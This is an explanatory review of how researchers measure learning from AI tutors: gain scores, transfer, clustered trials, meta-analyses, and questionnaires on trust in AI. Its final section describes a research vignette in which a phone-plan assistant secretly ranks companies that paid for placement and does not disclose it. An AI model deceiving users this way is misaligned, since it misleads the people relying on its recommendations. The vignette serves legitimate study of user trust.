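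Low reliability matters much less when comparing groups. Suppose every tutored student truly gains 10 points and every control student gains nothing. True gains don't differ within either group, so the reliability of the gains is zero. But with 100 students per group and an error of 13 points in each gain, the difference between the group averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 10-point effect would be easy to detect. In 1975, Overall and a colleague used an extreme case like this to show that unreliable gains can support powerful tests.

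According to Overall, the reliability of the two original tests still matters because measurement error weakens the correlation between them. Raw gains are more precise than post-test scores alone only if that correlation exceeds 0.5. The table shows how many participants a randomised study needs with each method, relative to 100 for the post-test alone, assuming both tests have the same variance.

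| Correlation between tests | Post-test alone | Raw gain | ANCOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 140 | 91 |
| 0.6 | 100 | 80 | 64 |
| 0.8 | 100 | 40 | 36 |

### What the test covers, and when people take it

A test can show little improvement in people who already answer nearly everything correctly, which is called a ceiling effect. In three of the lessons for tutors in *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors*, pre-test scores averaged between 0.92 and 0.98 out of 1, and gains were only 1.4% to 2.1%. The lessons may have taught more than these tests could measure. Northcutt and colleagues excluded 304 people who had scored above 24 out of 27 on the pre-test. This was sensible, but it means the results don't cover the strongest students. Among the remaining students who got 18 or more mathematics questions right, the advantage of AI tutoring over the control group was not statistically significant.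 They may have had less to learn, or the test may have been too easy to show what they learned.

The opposite problem arises when the test copies the practice material. A student who has seen a question with its answer can repeat the answer without understanding it, so a tutor that uses the test questions will look very effective. New questions on the same skills measure near transfer, which is applying what one learned to similar problems, while far transfer is applying it to a different kind of problem or in another setting. The GRE post-test measured near transfer because it matched the pre-test topic by topic and every AI tutor could use the student's pre-test answers.

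Success on one kind of test doesn't guarantee success on another. In the circuits experiment, the control group averaged 75.0% on a separate transfer test and the tutor group 71.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 30 participants, this result provides no evidence that the tutor's benefit transferred and only weak evidence that it didn't.

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in British classrooms, measured transfer by whether pupils succeeded on the next unit, which they attempted without tutoring. About 61% of pupils who had had a human tutor succeeded. Using ordinary schoolwork as the test avoids questions written to suit the tutor. However, the measure covers only pupils who went on to the next unit, and units differ in how much they build on one another.

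A test taken minutes after the lesson cannot show whether the learning lasts. *AI Cosmos* (2026), an experiment with three groups, gave everyone an immediate post-test, then tested 18 randomly chosen people from each group about four weeks later with new questions. Choosing them at random avoids relying on the most motivated volunteers, but with only 18 people per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is roughly ±0.65 standard deviations before any adjustment for the pre-test. Northcutt and colleagues did not run a delayed test. They argue that new models replace the ones under study before long-term results are ready, and that following a large sample costs more. Those are good practical reasons, but we don't know whether the 6.15 points would have lasted a month.

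The researcher must also decide whether people may use the AI during the test. If they may, the score measures what the person and the AI can do together. This is the right measure for someone who will always have the tool at work, but it shows little about what the person learned. The GRE tests were unaided, and the software recorded when students left the test page, but it could not detect a second device.

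### Assigning whole classes

Researchers in schools often assign classes or entire schools, because a teacher can't easily run two versions of a lesson in one room and pupils would share the chatbot with their friends. Pupils in the same class have the same teacher and timetable, so their results tend to be similar, and each extra pupil adds less information than an independent person would. For classes of $m$ pupils, the effective sample is the number of pupils divided by

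$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variance in scores that lies between classes. Suppose a trial has ten classes of 25 pupils and a $\rho$ of 0.2. The divisor is 5.8, so the 250 pupils are worth about 43 independent ones. Doubling the size of every class raises this only to about 46, while doubling the number of classes raises it to 86. With only one class per tutor, nobody could separate the tutor's effect from the teacher's, however many pupils there were.

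Treating students as independent makes results look more certain than they are. Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025), in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*, analysed a rating questionnaire that 1,517 students completed before and after a programme run by 89 teachers in 32 school districts. Calculations that left out the teachers or the students understated the error in the districts' average changes. Individual students' changes were the most reliable and districts' average changes the least, so averaging does not always make gains reliable enough to rank schools.

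Shared teachers can cause the same problem when researchers assign students individually. The GRE experiment had 140 sessions of human tutoring but only nine human tutors in each section, and some taught as many as 17 or 21 students. After allowing for shared tutors and for students who took both sections, the comparison of human and AI tutors had 1.59 effective degrees of freedom, a measure of how much independent information supports the estimate of error. Northcutt and colleagues still found equivalence when they left out the students who took both sections, which raised the figure to 7.44. They did not find it in either section when they used raw gains without adjusting for the pre-test. The comparison between AI tutoring and the control group is more reliable because neither group depended on a few human tutors.

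## What trials of AI tutors show about learning measures

In the GRE experiment, an hour with an AI tutor raised scores by about 0.30 standard deviations compared with an hour of unrelated videos. Results from other randomised trials of AI tutors range from a gain of more than one standard deviation to a loss of 0.37. The results differ partly because researchers measured learning in different ways. Some tested students minutes after a lesson, while others waited a week, used a school's ordinary tests or looked up course grades. The trials also differed in how the tutor behaved, how much students used it and what the comparison group did.

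### A test straight after the lesson

In *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, Kestin, Miller and colleagues (2025) divided 194 students on a Harvard physics course into two groups to compare an AI tutor with good teaching. One group studied a topic at home with a tutor built for the course, while the other worked through problems on it in class with experienced instructors. The following week the groups swapped and studied a second topic.

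The median score was 2.75 points before the lessons, 4.5 after the AI lesson and 3.5 after the class. The gains were therefore 1.75 and 0.75 points, which is why KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time* says students learned more than twice as much, although the final scores differ by only one point. The advantage was between 0.73 and 1.3 standard deviations, depending on how it was calculated. The AI lesson took a median of 49 minutes, compared with about 60 for the class.

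The class was a serious alternative to the AI tutor, so the result does not just show that teaching is better than no teaching. But some of the advantage for the students at home may have come from going at their own pace and repeating steps without anyone watching, rather than from the AI. The researchers tested students only right after the lesson, so it is unknown how much of the advantage lasted until the final exam.

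Fischer, Rau and Rilke found a much smaller effect when the comparison group also studied privately. They gave 334 university students 25 minutes to prepare for an economics exam, with a reward for doing well. One group had only textbook material, a second could use an AI tutor after some independent reading, and a third could use it throughout. Access to the tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and the third group scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than the second. If the two AI groups were the same size, the tutor raised scores by about 0.33 standard deviations for students who had it throughout and about 0.12 for those who had to read first.

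### Practice with AI, then an exam without it

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues (2025) had nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey practise mathematics without AI, with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, or with a version of GPT-4 that gave hints and withheld the answers. The students then took an exam without AI.

| Group | Practice grades compared with no AI | Exam grades compared with no AI |
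|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT-4 restricted to hints | 127% higher | no clear difference |

These percentages are relative to the grades of students without AI. If those students had averaged 50 marks on the exam, the students with ordinary GPT-4 would have averaged about 41.5. The percentages are not effect sizes, so comparing the 17% fall with Fischer and colleagues' 0.23 would require knowing how widely the exam grades varied.

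A researcher with only the practice grades would have recommended both versions of GPT-4, but on the exam one version did harm and the other had no detectable benefit. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, suggest that students with the restricted version may have lost interest once they realised it would not give them answers. That is hard to reconcile with their practice grades, which were the highest of the three groups. It seems more likely that the hints helped students finish each problem without teaching them to start the next one alone.

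Unrestricted access harmed learning in Turkey and helped it in Fischer and colleagues' experiment, but "unrestricted" meant different things in the two trials. The Turkish students could ask GPT-4 to solve the practice problems. Fischer and colleagues' students could question the tutor from the first minute, but they were reading a textbook rather than solving problems, so they had less to copy.

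### The next question and the next topic

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports a trial in British classrooms on the mathematics platform Eedi, with three outcome measures, each further removed from the help pupils received. The 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, worked through short units of multiple-choice questions. When a pupil got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform offered either a pre-written hint or a text chat with a tutor. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to hints or chats, then randomly assigned each chat to a human tutor or to LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. A human tutor checked every message LearnLM drafted and approved about three quarters with almost no changes, so the trial tested a supervised AI.

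| Share of pupils who succeeded | Hint | Human tutor | Supervised AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any correct answer on the topic after the help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

Human tutors outperformed hints by 26 points on the repeated question, by 8 points on the topic and by less than 5 points on the next topic. The first gap is wide partly because the tutor had just discussed that question with the pupil. The second measure leaves little room for improvement, since pupils with hints already succeeded 87% of the time. The next topic is the best test of learning of the three, and there the AI outperformed human tutors by 5.5 points, with an interval from −1.4 to 12.4. The AI was probably better, but the data are also consistent with no difference.

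The platform assigned each chat separately, so the same pupil could get a human tutor one day and the AI the next. This allows a more precise comparison of how pupils did on the next question, but it rules out comparing human and AI tutors on a test at the end of the trial, because most pupils might have had both by then.

Eedi and Google DeepMind solved that problem in a trial with 1,179 pupils in ten schools, in which each pupil kept the same kind of help for ten weeks. According to The 74's *5 things you should know about new AI tutor study* (2026), pupils with any kind of tutor answered similar follow-up questions correctly 56% to 58% of the time, against 43% for pupils with the platform's standard help. Human and AI tutors did equally well. The AI's slight lead in the earlier trial was on the next topic rather than on similar questions, so the new result is not necessarily the shift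 that The 74 describes.

Measures taken inside the platform can also show how AI helps human tutors. In a trial with more than 700 tutors and 1,000 students, *Tutor CoPilot* (2024) found that students whose tutors received live advice from an AI were 4 percentage points more likely to master their mathematics topics. The difference was 9 points for students of low-rated tutors. The comparison group also had human tutors, so the 4 points are what the AI added.

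### A test one week later

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran an experiment with more than 6,000 middle-school students in Tennessee to test whether an AI tutor improves a practice program and whether students should have to master each exercise before moving on. When students logged in, the software randomly set whether they had the AI tutor. It also randomly set whether they had to answer three questions in a row correctly before continuing. Everyone practised for one class period and took a short test about a week later. The test covered one topic the student had practised and another that the software had given to other students, so the student's score on the unpractised topic served as a check.

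The mastery rule made practice look much more successful. On the first exercise, it raised the share of students who got three correct answers in a row by 28.7 points, but it produced no clear gain on the test a week later. Students under the rule also attempted 4.6 more questions but got only 1.2 more right. Some may have kept answering until they got three in a row by luck, which the rule would count as mastery.

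Students with the AI tutor worked more slowly, completing about one question fewer on the first exercise, but they were more likely to be right on their next attempt after a mistake. A week later, students who had both the AI and the mastery rule scored about three percentage points higher than students with the rule alone on the question matching that first exercise. They did no better on the matching question from the unpractised topic, which suggests that the gain came from the practice rather than a chance difference in ability.

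The three-point gain was small and only marginally significant. It was also the clearest result among several combinations of exercise, topic and rule, and the clearest of several noisy estimates usually overstates the true effect. Still, the gain was about as large as the benefit of the practice itself, and the comparison group had the same videos, exercises and worked solutions. The students had only one lesson with the tutor, so a gain of several tenths of a standard deviation was unlikely.

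### A school's standard tests

Standard school tests cover far more than any tutor teaches in a few weeks, and researchers can't write them to suit the tutor. Pupils in the larger Eedi trial took one such test, Star Maths, before and after the ten weeks. Among the 916 who took it both times, pupils with an AI tutor scored about the same as those given the standard help, and pupils with a human tutor scored slightly lower, perhaps because long chats left them time for fewer topics.

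The trial could have missed a worthwhile effect, so this flat result is weaker evidence than it seems. Each pupil practised for between five and six hours, in one lesson of 30 to 35 minutes a week, and the comparison group practised for just as long. If the 916 pupils were split evenly among the trial's four kinds of help, each group had about 229. After adjustment for a first test that correlates at 0.8 with the second, chance alone could still produce a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two such groups.

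*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a longer trial in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. Students who were behind in mathematics attended daily remedial sessions. The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three year groups in each school to spend those sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, where they could open the AI tutor Khanmigo with one click. The other year groups had their usual remedial lessons, often with other practice software but no AI tutor.

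Over a school year, the programme raised scores on the district's mathematics test by about 0.06 standard deviations. The effect was 0.02 in the first year and 0.08 in the second, when students practised more, although the difference between the years could be chance. These figures are based on the standard deviation of scores among all students in the schools. The comparison group's scores had a smaller standard deviation, and dividing the same second-year gain by it gives an effect of 0.12.

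Oreopoulos and Low kept every student who had ever started the remedial sessions in their analysis, including those who improved enough to leave. By the last term, 40% of the students in the data had left. Dropping them would have removed the students the programme had helped most from the Khan Academy group and made those who remained look like poor learners. Keeping them protects the comparison but dilutes the effect, since many students in the later terms were no longer using the program.

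Khan Academy imports each student's test scores and sets exercises in the four areas of mathematics that the test covers, so students may have improved more at what the test measures than at mathematics in general. Oreopoulos and Low plan to add results from Tennessee's state test, which is not linked to the program.

Google DeepMind reported a larger effect from its 2026 trial in Sierra Leone, where teachers led lessons with the company's Gemini tutor for eight weeks. In the trial of 1,763 students, the gain in mathematics was about 0.26 standard deviations, which the company described as more than a year of typical progress. That conversion depends on how fast students normally learn. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, describes a study in Arizona that equated 0.11 standard deviations with about three months of learning. At that rate, 0.26 would equal about seven months,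 so "months of learning" are a poor way to compare trials in different countries.

### Course grades

Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* that an AI tutor lowered grades. In a study of 2,379 undergraduates at the University of Maryland, they matched 30 instructors who taught the same or similar courses and randomly chose 15 to add a chatbot to their courses for the autumn 2025 term. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o and answered from the course materials. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower where students had the chatbot.

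The published abstract gives only that figure for grades. Another version of the paper, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, also reports a fall of 0.29 across all courses, with a p-value below 0.10 but not below the usual threshold of 0.05. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, writes that the chatbot "marginally reduced" grades. A fall of 0.29 or 0.37 is large for an education trial, and "marginally" describes only the statistical evidence for the smaller figure.

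Course grades matter more to students than researchers' tests do, but they reflect more than learning. Instructors set and mark the work, so one strict marker among the 15 with the chatbot lowers the grades of a whole class. Matching instructors reduces this problem but does not remove it, because two people teaching the same course can mark differently. Many courses also give credit for taking part. Students in the chatbot courses recorded 0.90 standard deviations less participation on the course website, which includes assignments, quizzes and discussion posts. They may have lost some marks for work they did not hand in, regardless of what they knew.

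*Let's Chat* (2022), an experiment in large undergraduate courses, found that messages from a chatbot without generative AI raised students' final grades and increased their use of support such as tutoring. That chatbot messaged students first, while the Maryland one responded only when asked.

### Being offered a tutor and using one

Most of these researchers randomised the offer of a tutor. Comparing everyone who was offered the tutor with everyone who was not gives the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect. This effect is useful to a school deciding whether to buy the tutor, because some students will ignore it in any school. Palmer describes the Maryland trial as a comparison of users with nonusers, which is a much weaker design.

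If the offer affects only the people who take it up, a researcher can also estimate the effect on them:

$$\text{effect on participants} = \frac{\text{effect of the offer}}{\text{share who took it up because of the offer}}$$

In the second year in Tennessee, the effect of the offer was 0.084 standard deviations, and students in the Khan Academy group were in the remedial programme for 61% of their time in the study. Dividing 0.084 by 0.61 gives an estimated effect of about 0.14 standard deviations for a student who stayed in the programme all year. The division adds no evidence, because it rescales the effect and its margin of error together, and the estimate will be wrong if students keep some benefit after they leave.

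The 0.14 is also the effect of practising on Khan Academy with an AI tutor available, not of talking to the AI. Oreopoulos and Low had records of every message 563 students sent in the second year. Of these students, 96% wrote to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student sent it nothing on two thirds of practice days and used it in only 17% of exercise sessions where they made a mistake. Only 14.5% of messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The rest were mostly bare answers to the tutor's questions, clicks on suggested prompts and replies such as "idk".

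The gain per hour of practice was 0.0072 standard deviations. Earlier research on Khan Academy without the AI had found 0.0047 on average and up to 0.0086 in the classrooms that used the site best. The trial therefore gives no reason to credit the AI with the gain. It also does not rule out that the AI helped, because the offer increased both practice and conversation. Separating their effects would have required a third group with Khan Academy but no Khanmigo.

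Applying the same formula to the Maryland result makes it harder to believe. Only about 15% of the students with access to the chatbot ever used it, as Bartanen (2026) points out in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?* If the whole fall of 0.29 standard deviations came from those students, they lost about 1.9 standard deviations on average, enough to take an average student down to the bottom 3% of the class. About 40% of the users had only one session, which is very unlikely to lower a grade that much.

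The fall must therefore have another cause, or be partly due to chance in which 15 instructors got the chatbot. Students and teachers might have behaved differently in courses that officially offered AI, for instance by using ChatGPT more freely, which the trial could not observe. Bartanen, an education professor, concludes that the paper's main claims lack support. The trial is still decent evidence that a university should not expect better grades from adding a chatbot to its course pages. But it provides very little evidence about how AI tutoring affects students, because only two instructors ended the term with the chatbot in the mode that guides students to an answer. The rest left it on the setting that answers directly, or switched it back.

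Comparing users with nonusers does not reliably measure a tutor's effect, because students choose whether to use it. In the Arizona study that Barshay describes, 6,000 middle-school students had access to an AI tutor called Goblins. Those who solved more than 50 problems over the year scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who did less. The study had no random assignment, and students who do more optional mathematics might have improved anyway.

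Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, show that this concern is realistic. In two trials of an AI reading tutor in American elementary schools, only 61% and 53% of the children working alone ever used it, even though they had time set aside. The children who used it were more likely to be high achievers. Children randomly assigned a human helper to keep them engaged read 71% and 80% more stories. But this added between one and four minutes of use a week, when the provider recommends 30, and reading scores did not improve.

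### How much the measure explains

Several trials used more than one measure on the same students, with the same tutor and comparison group, so only the measure changes within each row of this table.

| Trial and comparison | During or soon after the help | Later, or without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues: ordinary GPT-4 against no AI | practice grades 48% higher | exam grades 17% lower |
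| *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*: human tutor against hints | 26 points more success on the same question | 5 points more on the next topic |
| The 74: tutoring against standard help | 13 to 15 points more success on similar questions | no gain on Star Maths |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues: mastery rule against no rule | 29 points more students with three correct in a row | no clear gain after a week |

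The benefit shrinks, vanishes or reverses in every row. The choice of measure alone can therefore change a result from a large success to a failure, and a developer who reports only how well people do with a chatbot's help has shown very little about learning.

The choice of measure only partly explains why results differ. In Turkey, students with ordinary GPT-4 and students with the restricted version sat the same exams, but only the ordinary version lowered grades, so the difference came from the tutor's design. Fischer and colleagues' two AI groups differed only in when students could use the tutor, and the gap between them was nearly as large as the tutor's average benefit.

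The choice of comparison group explains less of the difference in effect sizes between trials than one might expect. A tutor should show a larger effect against a weak alternative, but the largest effect comes from the Harvard trial, which compared the tutor with a well-taught class. The comparison matters more in the two Tennessee trials. In the experiment with the mastery rule, the comparison group had the same practice software, so the trial measured only what the AI tutor added to it. In the Khan Academy trial, many students in the comparison group had other practice software, so the 0.06 gain is for the whole programme compared with the remedial lessons that the schools already gave.

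How much students used the tutor fits the results better. The trials at Harvard, where the tutor was the lesson, and in Sierra Leone, where teachers led the sessions, both found clear gains. In the Khan Academy trial students could ignore the tutor, and in Maryland nearly all of them did. But use and measure tend to vary together. In a short experiment, everyone uses the tutor and is tested right afterwards, while in a year-long trial, students decide how much to use it and are assessed with the school's tests. Either difference could explain the gap between Harvard's 0.73 or more and Tennessee's 0.06, and comparing more trials of these two types would not separate their effects.

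In the larger Eedi trial, the platform opened a tutoring chat after every mistake, so pupils did not have to ask for help. The tutors improved pupils' answers to similar questions but did not detectably change their scores on a general mathematics test. Low use cannot explain the lack of a detectable change, so the likely reasons are the breadth of the test and the few hours of practice. A year-long trial with the same automatic help and a standard test at the end would show whether gains on particular topics add up to higher scores on that test.

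### Meta-analyses of ChatGPT and learning

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average effect. Each study's effect size $d_i$ gets a weight $w_i$, and the pooled effect is

$$\bar{d} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}$$

The simplest way to pool studies gives more weight to precise ones, roughly in proportion to their size. If an experiment with 40 students finds an effect of 0.90 and one with 4,000 finds 0.05, the pooled effect is about 0.06. Education researchers usually assume that the true effect differs between studies, so they use a random-effects model, which makes the weights more equal. The same two studies then average about 0.4. This assumption is sensible for AI tutors, but it can give small experiments a large influence on the average.

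*39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor in Indiana, audited 14 of them and found serious errors in the statistics and in the choice of studies. Those 14 had more than 3,000 citations. Some of the underlying studies cited papers on generative AI that were supposedly published before the technology was public, and some reference links led to unrelated work. A Nature portfolio journal retracted one meta-analysis almost a year after publishing it in May 2025, following a complaint by two Norwegian scholars.

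The comparison groups in the underlying studies were often weak. In one, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor and AI did better than students with no study sessions. The AI may have added nothing to the benefit of three hours of weekly study. Other studies did not measure learning. One measured whether students felt less anxious after chatting with a bot, which is reasonable to study but cannot be averaged with exam scores to estimate an effect on learning.

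Some studies let students use the AI during the test, and pooling their results with those from unaided tests causes similar confusion. Bastani and colleagues' trial could enter a meta-analysis as a large gain or as a loss, depending on whether the analyst used the practice grades or the exam grades. According to Oreopoulos and colleagues' summary of Stanford SCALE's review, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, students often perform better while they have AI, but the evidence on what they can later do alone is limited and mixed.

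Publication bias, the tendency for studies with positive results to be published more often, can produce large pooled effects even when AI has no effect. If hundreds of experiments each had 20 students per group and there were no true effect, about one in 40 would find a significant benefit by chance. Those experiments would report an average effect of roughly 0.75 standard deviations, because a small study needs a large difference to reach significance. If journals published only those experiments, a meta-analysis would find an effect of 0.75. If the true effect were 0.2, the published average would rise only to about 0.8, so the pooled effect would be almost no help in judging whether the tutors work.

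Journals do publish some unfavourable results, but O'Neill found that two thirds of the calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Meta-analysts can look for signs of publication bias, such as small studies that report larger effects than big ones. The trials of AI tutors fit that pattern, since the largest effect came from 194 students at Harvard and far smaller ones came from thousands of students in Tennessee. But the small trials also used tests that matched the teaching more closely, and their students used the tutors more reliably, so the pattern does not prove that anyone suppressed bad results.

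Justin Reich, who directs a teaching laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, says that all of the meta-analyses are flawed. O'Neill's audit covered 14 of the 39 and only a sample of the studies inside them, so it does not establish this for the other 25. Beth Tipton, a meta-analysis specialist at Northwestern University, objects to any of them with a broad enough scope. She compares a meta-analysis of AI in education to one of mathematics education, where the answer depends on how someone teaches it. Giving students access to a general chatbot and adding AI to a practice program are different treatments, so an average of their effects describes neither.

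Stanford SCALE's *Research Study Repository* listed 172 randomised trials of the impact of AI in December 2026. These include a trial of AI for preventing depression and another of an assistant that helps teachers plan lessons, so a much smaller number compare the same kind of tutor on the same kind of test. O'Neill is conducting his own meta-analysis of the 44 experiments he counts as well designed, and it is producing much less favourable results than the published ones.

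## Questionnaires on trust in AI

People's trust in a chatbot doesn't necessarily match how much they learn from it, so researchers measure the two separately. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measure trust in AI with questionnaires. The most popular is a set of 12 statements that Jiun-Yin Jian, Ann Bisantz and Colin Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. Papers refer to this same questionnaire as the Trust between People and Automation scale (TPA), the Trust in Automation Scale (TIAS) or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey.

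### From words to statements

In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) started from what people mean by "trust", whereas earlier questionnaires took their statements from theories of trust. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English sorted 138 words by whether they were positively related, negatively related or unrelated to trust. The students also wrote descriptions of trust and distrust, which supplied more words. The researchers kept 96 words after dropping most of those the students thought irrelevant, as well as words such as "assertion" that some students linked to trust and others to distrust.

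Next, 120 people rated how closely the 96 words were related to trust or to distrust. In a final experiment, participants judged how similar pairs of words from a shorter list were. A cluster analysis sorted the words into 12 groups based on these judgements, and the researchers wrote one statement for each group.

They also concluded that trust and distrust are opposites, because the average ratings of words for trust and for distrust had a correlation of about −0.95. This correlation was calculated across 96 words, not across people. It was bound to be strong, because words like "honesty" are associated with trust and words like "betray" with distrust. It shows that "trust" and "distrust" have opposite meanings in English. Ratings for "love" and "hate" would also have a strong negative correlation, yet people can feel both about the same job. The data could not show whether one person can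 trust and distrust the same system, because no one in that experiment rated a system, and each person rated the words for only trust or only distrust.

Expert reviewers rated the scale 46% in the HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation* (2025) because they could tick only 6 of 13 features of good scale development. They point out that participants judged single words, and that the researchers may never have tested the finished statements. The 2000 paper also has no definition of trust, no reliability figure and no test of validity.

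The last statement is about being familiar with the system. The students thought familiarity was unrelated to trust, and Jian and colleagues kept the word only because earlier questionnaires had used it. Scharowski and colleagues' data seem to support the students' view. The familiarity statement has a loading of 0.49 on the trust factor, so the factor explains only about a quarter of the statement's variance. The other six trust statements load at 0.75 to 0.96.

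### One total or two scores

Respondents rate 12 statements from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). The first five express distrust and the other seven express trust. Two people rating the same chatbot may have very different experience with it. For example, one may have used it for a year and know that it writes good code but invents references, while the other may have first opened it the day before.

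| No. | Sense of the statement | Experienced user | Newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It is deceptive | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | It behaves in an underhanded way | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | I am suspicious of its intent, actions or outputs | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | I am wary of it | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | What it does will cause harm | 4 | 2 |
| 6 | I am confident in it | 5 | 3 |
| 7 | It provides security | 4 | 3 |
| 8 | It has integrity | 4 | 3 |
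| 9 | It is dependable | 5 | 3 |
| 10 | It is reliable | 5 | 3 |
| 11 | I can trust it | 5 | 3 |
| 12 | I am familiar with it | 7 | 2 |

Some researchers calculate one total. They reverse the five distrust ratings by subtracting each from 8, then average all 12. Others leave the ratings as they are and calculate a distrust score from statements 1 to 5 and a trust score from statements 6 to 12. If $T$ is the trust score and $D$ the distrust score, the total is

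$$\text{total} = \frac{7T + 5(8 - D)}{12}$$

The experienced user scores 5.0 for trust and 5.0 for distrust, and the newcomer scores 2.86 and 2.0, but both get a total of 4.17. The experienced user has a specific complaint, which a developer could address by stopping the invented references, while the newcomer has no grounds for an opinion yet. A developer who sees only the totals would miss this difference and think that both feel the same lukewarm trust.

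Scharowski and colleagues take this argument from research on trust between people, which distinguishes four combinations of high or low trust with high or low distrust. They regard high trust with high distrust as a sensible attitude to general-purpose chatbots, which do some tasks well and others badly. For example, a person might rely on a chatbot for poems but not for scientific literature. The formula also gives a practical reason to publish both scores, since readers can calculate the total from them but not the reverse.

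### Videos of good and bad AI

Factor analysis can test whether real answers fall into two groups. Scharowski and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through an online platform and kept 1,485 after checking the data, all adults in the United States. Each person watched one video of a chatbot and one of an automated vehicle, and one system behaved well and the other badly. The good chatbot answered basic questions correctly, saying for example that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The good vehicle drove safely through a city, while the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants rated the 12 statements after each video, with "AI" in place of "system", which gave 2,970 questionnaires.

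| Model of the 12 statements | RMSEA | SRMR | CFI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.887 |
| Two factors, trust and distrust | 0.103 | 0.051 | 0.952 |
| Usual standard | up to 0.06 good, above 0.10 poor | 0.08 or less | 0.95 or more |

The one-factor model falls short of the standard on every index. The two-factor model meets it on two, but its RMSEA is still slightly in the poor range, so its fit is acceptable at best. Cronbach's alpha was 0.94 for the trust statements and 0.88 for the distrust statements.

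The scores distinguished clearly between good and bad systems:

| Average rating | Good chatbot | Bad chatbot | Good vehicle | Bad vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (1 to 7) | 4.57 | 2.00 | 4.10 | 2.06 |
| Distrust (1 to 7) | 2.31 | 4.81 | 2.90 | 4.95 |
| Perceived risk (0 to 100) | 8.28 | 45.94 | 39.27 | 89.20 |

Whether the system behaved well accounted for 45% of the variance in trust and 41% of the variance in distrust. For the chatbot, the gap between the good and bad versions works out at about 2.0 standard deviations on trust and 1.8 on distrust. Whether people had watched a chatbot or a vehicle made almost no difference to either score.

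These effects are large, but the test was easy, because almost any question about trust would distinguish a chatbot that can count from one that cannot. The good chatbot is also an odd example of trust. The usual definition of trust requires uncertainty and the possibility of harm, and viewers rated the risk in that video at 8 out of 100.

The trust and distrust scores had a strong correlation of −0.70, but this figure pools the good and bad systems, and people who had just watched a failure reported low trust and high distrust. A rough estimate from the published averages and standard deviations puts the correlation among people who watched the same video at about −0.46, which means the two scores share only about a fifth of their variance. Most chatbot studies ask people about a single chatbot, so the lower figure is the relevant one for them, and combining trust and distrust into a single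 total would lose more information than the −0.70 suggests.

### Descriptions of good and bad AI

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports four studies by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and two Australian universities. The participants, about 900 people in the United States, read short vignettes and imagined themselves as the user. In one vignette, an AI assistant on a comparison website helped the reader choose a phone plan. In the bad version, the plan it ranked first had poor reception and too little data, and the reader was stuck with it for six months. In the good version, the assistant showed the best plans and the reader was pleased with the choice.

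The first study, with 270 people, varied how well the AI performed in this way. The second, with another 270, varied its integrity. In the dishonest version of the phone-plan story, the assistant put companies at the top of the list because they had paid for the placement, and didn't say so. Each score below is a single total from 1 to 7.

| System | What varied | Bad version | Good version | Difference in standard deviations |
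|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | performance | 2.95 | 4.55 | 1.6 |
| Phone-plan assistant | performance | 3.38 | 5.03 | 1.9 |
| Medical diagnosis app | performance | 2.66 | 4.66 | 1.9 |
| Self-driving car | integrity | 3.03 | 4.78 | 1.6 |
| Phone-plan assistant | integrity | 2.83 | 5.09 | 2.5 |
| Flight-booking app | integrity | 3.18 | 4.83 | 1.5 |

Alpha for the 12 statements was 0.94 in both studies. As a rough reference point, the table shows that even a system the researchers described as entirely satisfactory scored only about 5 out of 7. This may be partly because readers cannot judge some statements from a short story, such as whether the system provides security. The scores may also be slightly too high. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?*, found evidence that the original form of the scale skews answers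 towards positive ratings. This bias matters less when researchers compare two versions of a chatbot with the same form, because it affects both.

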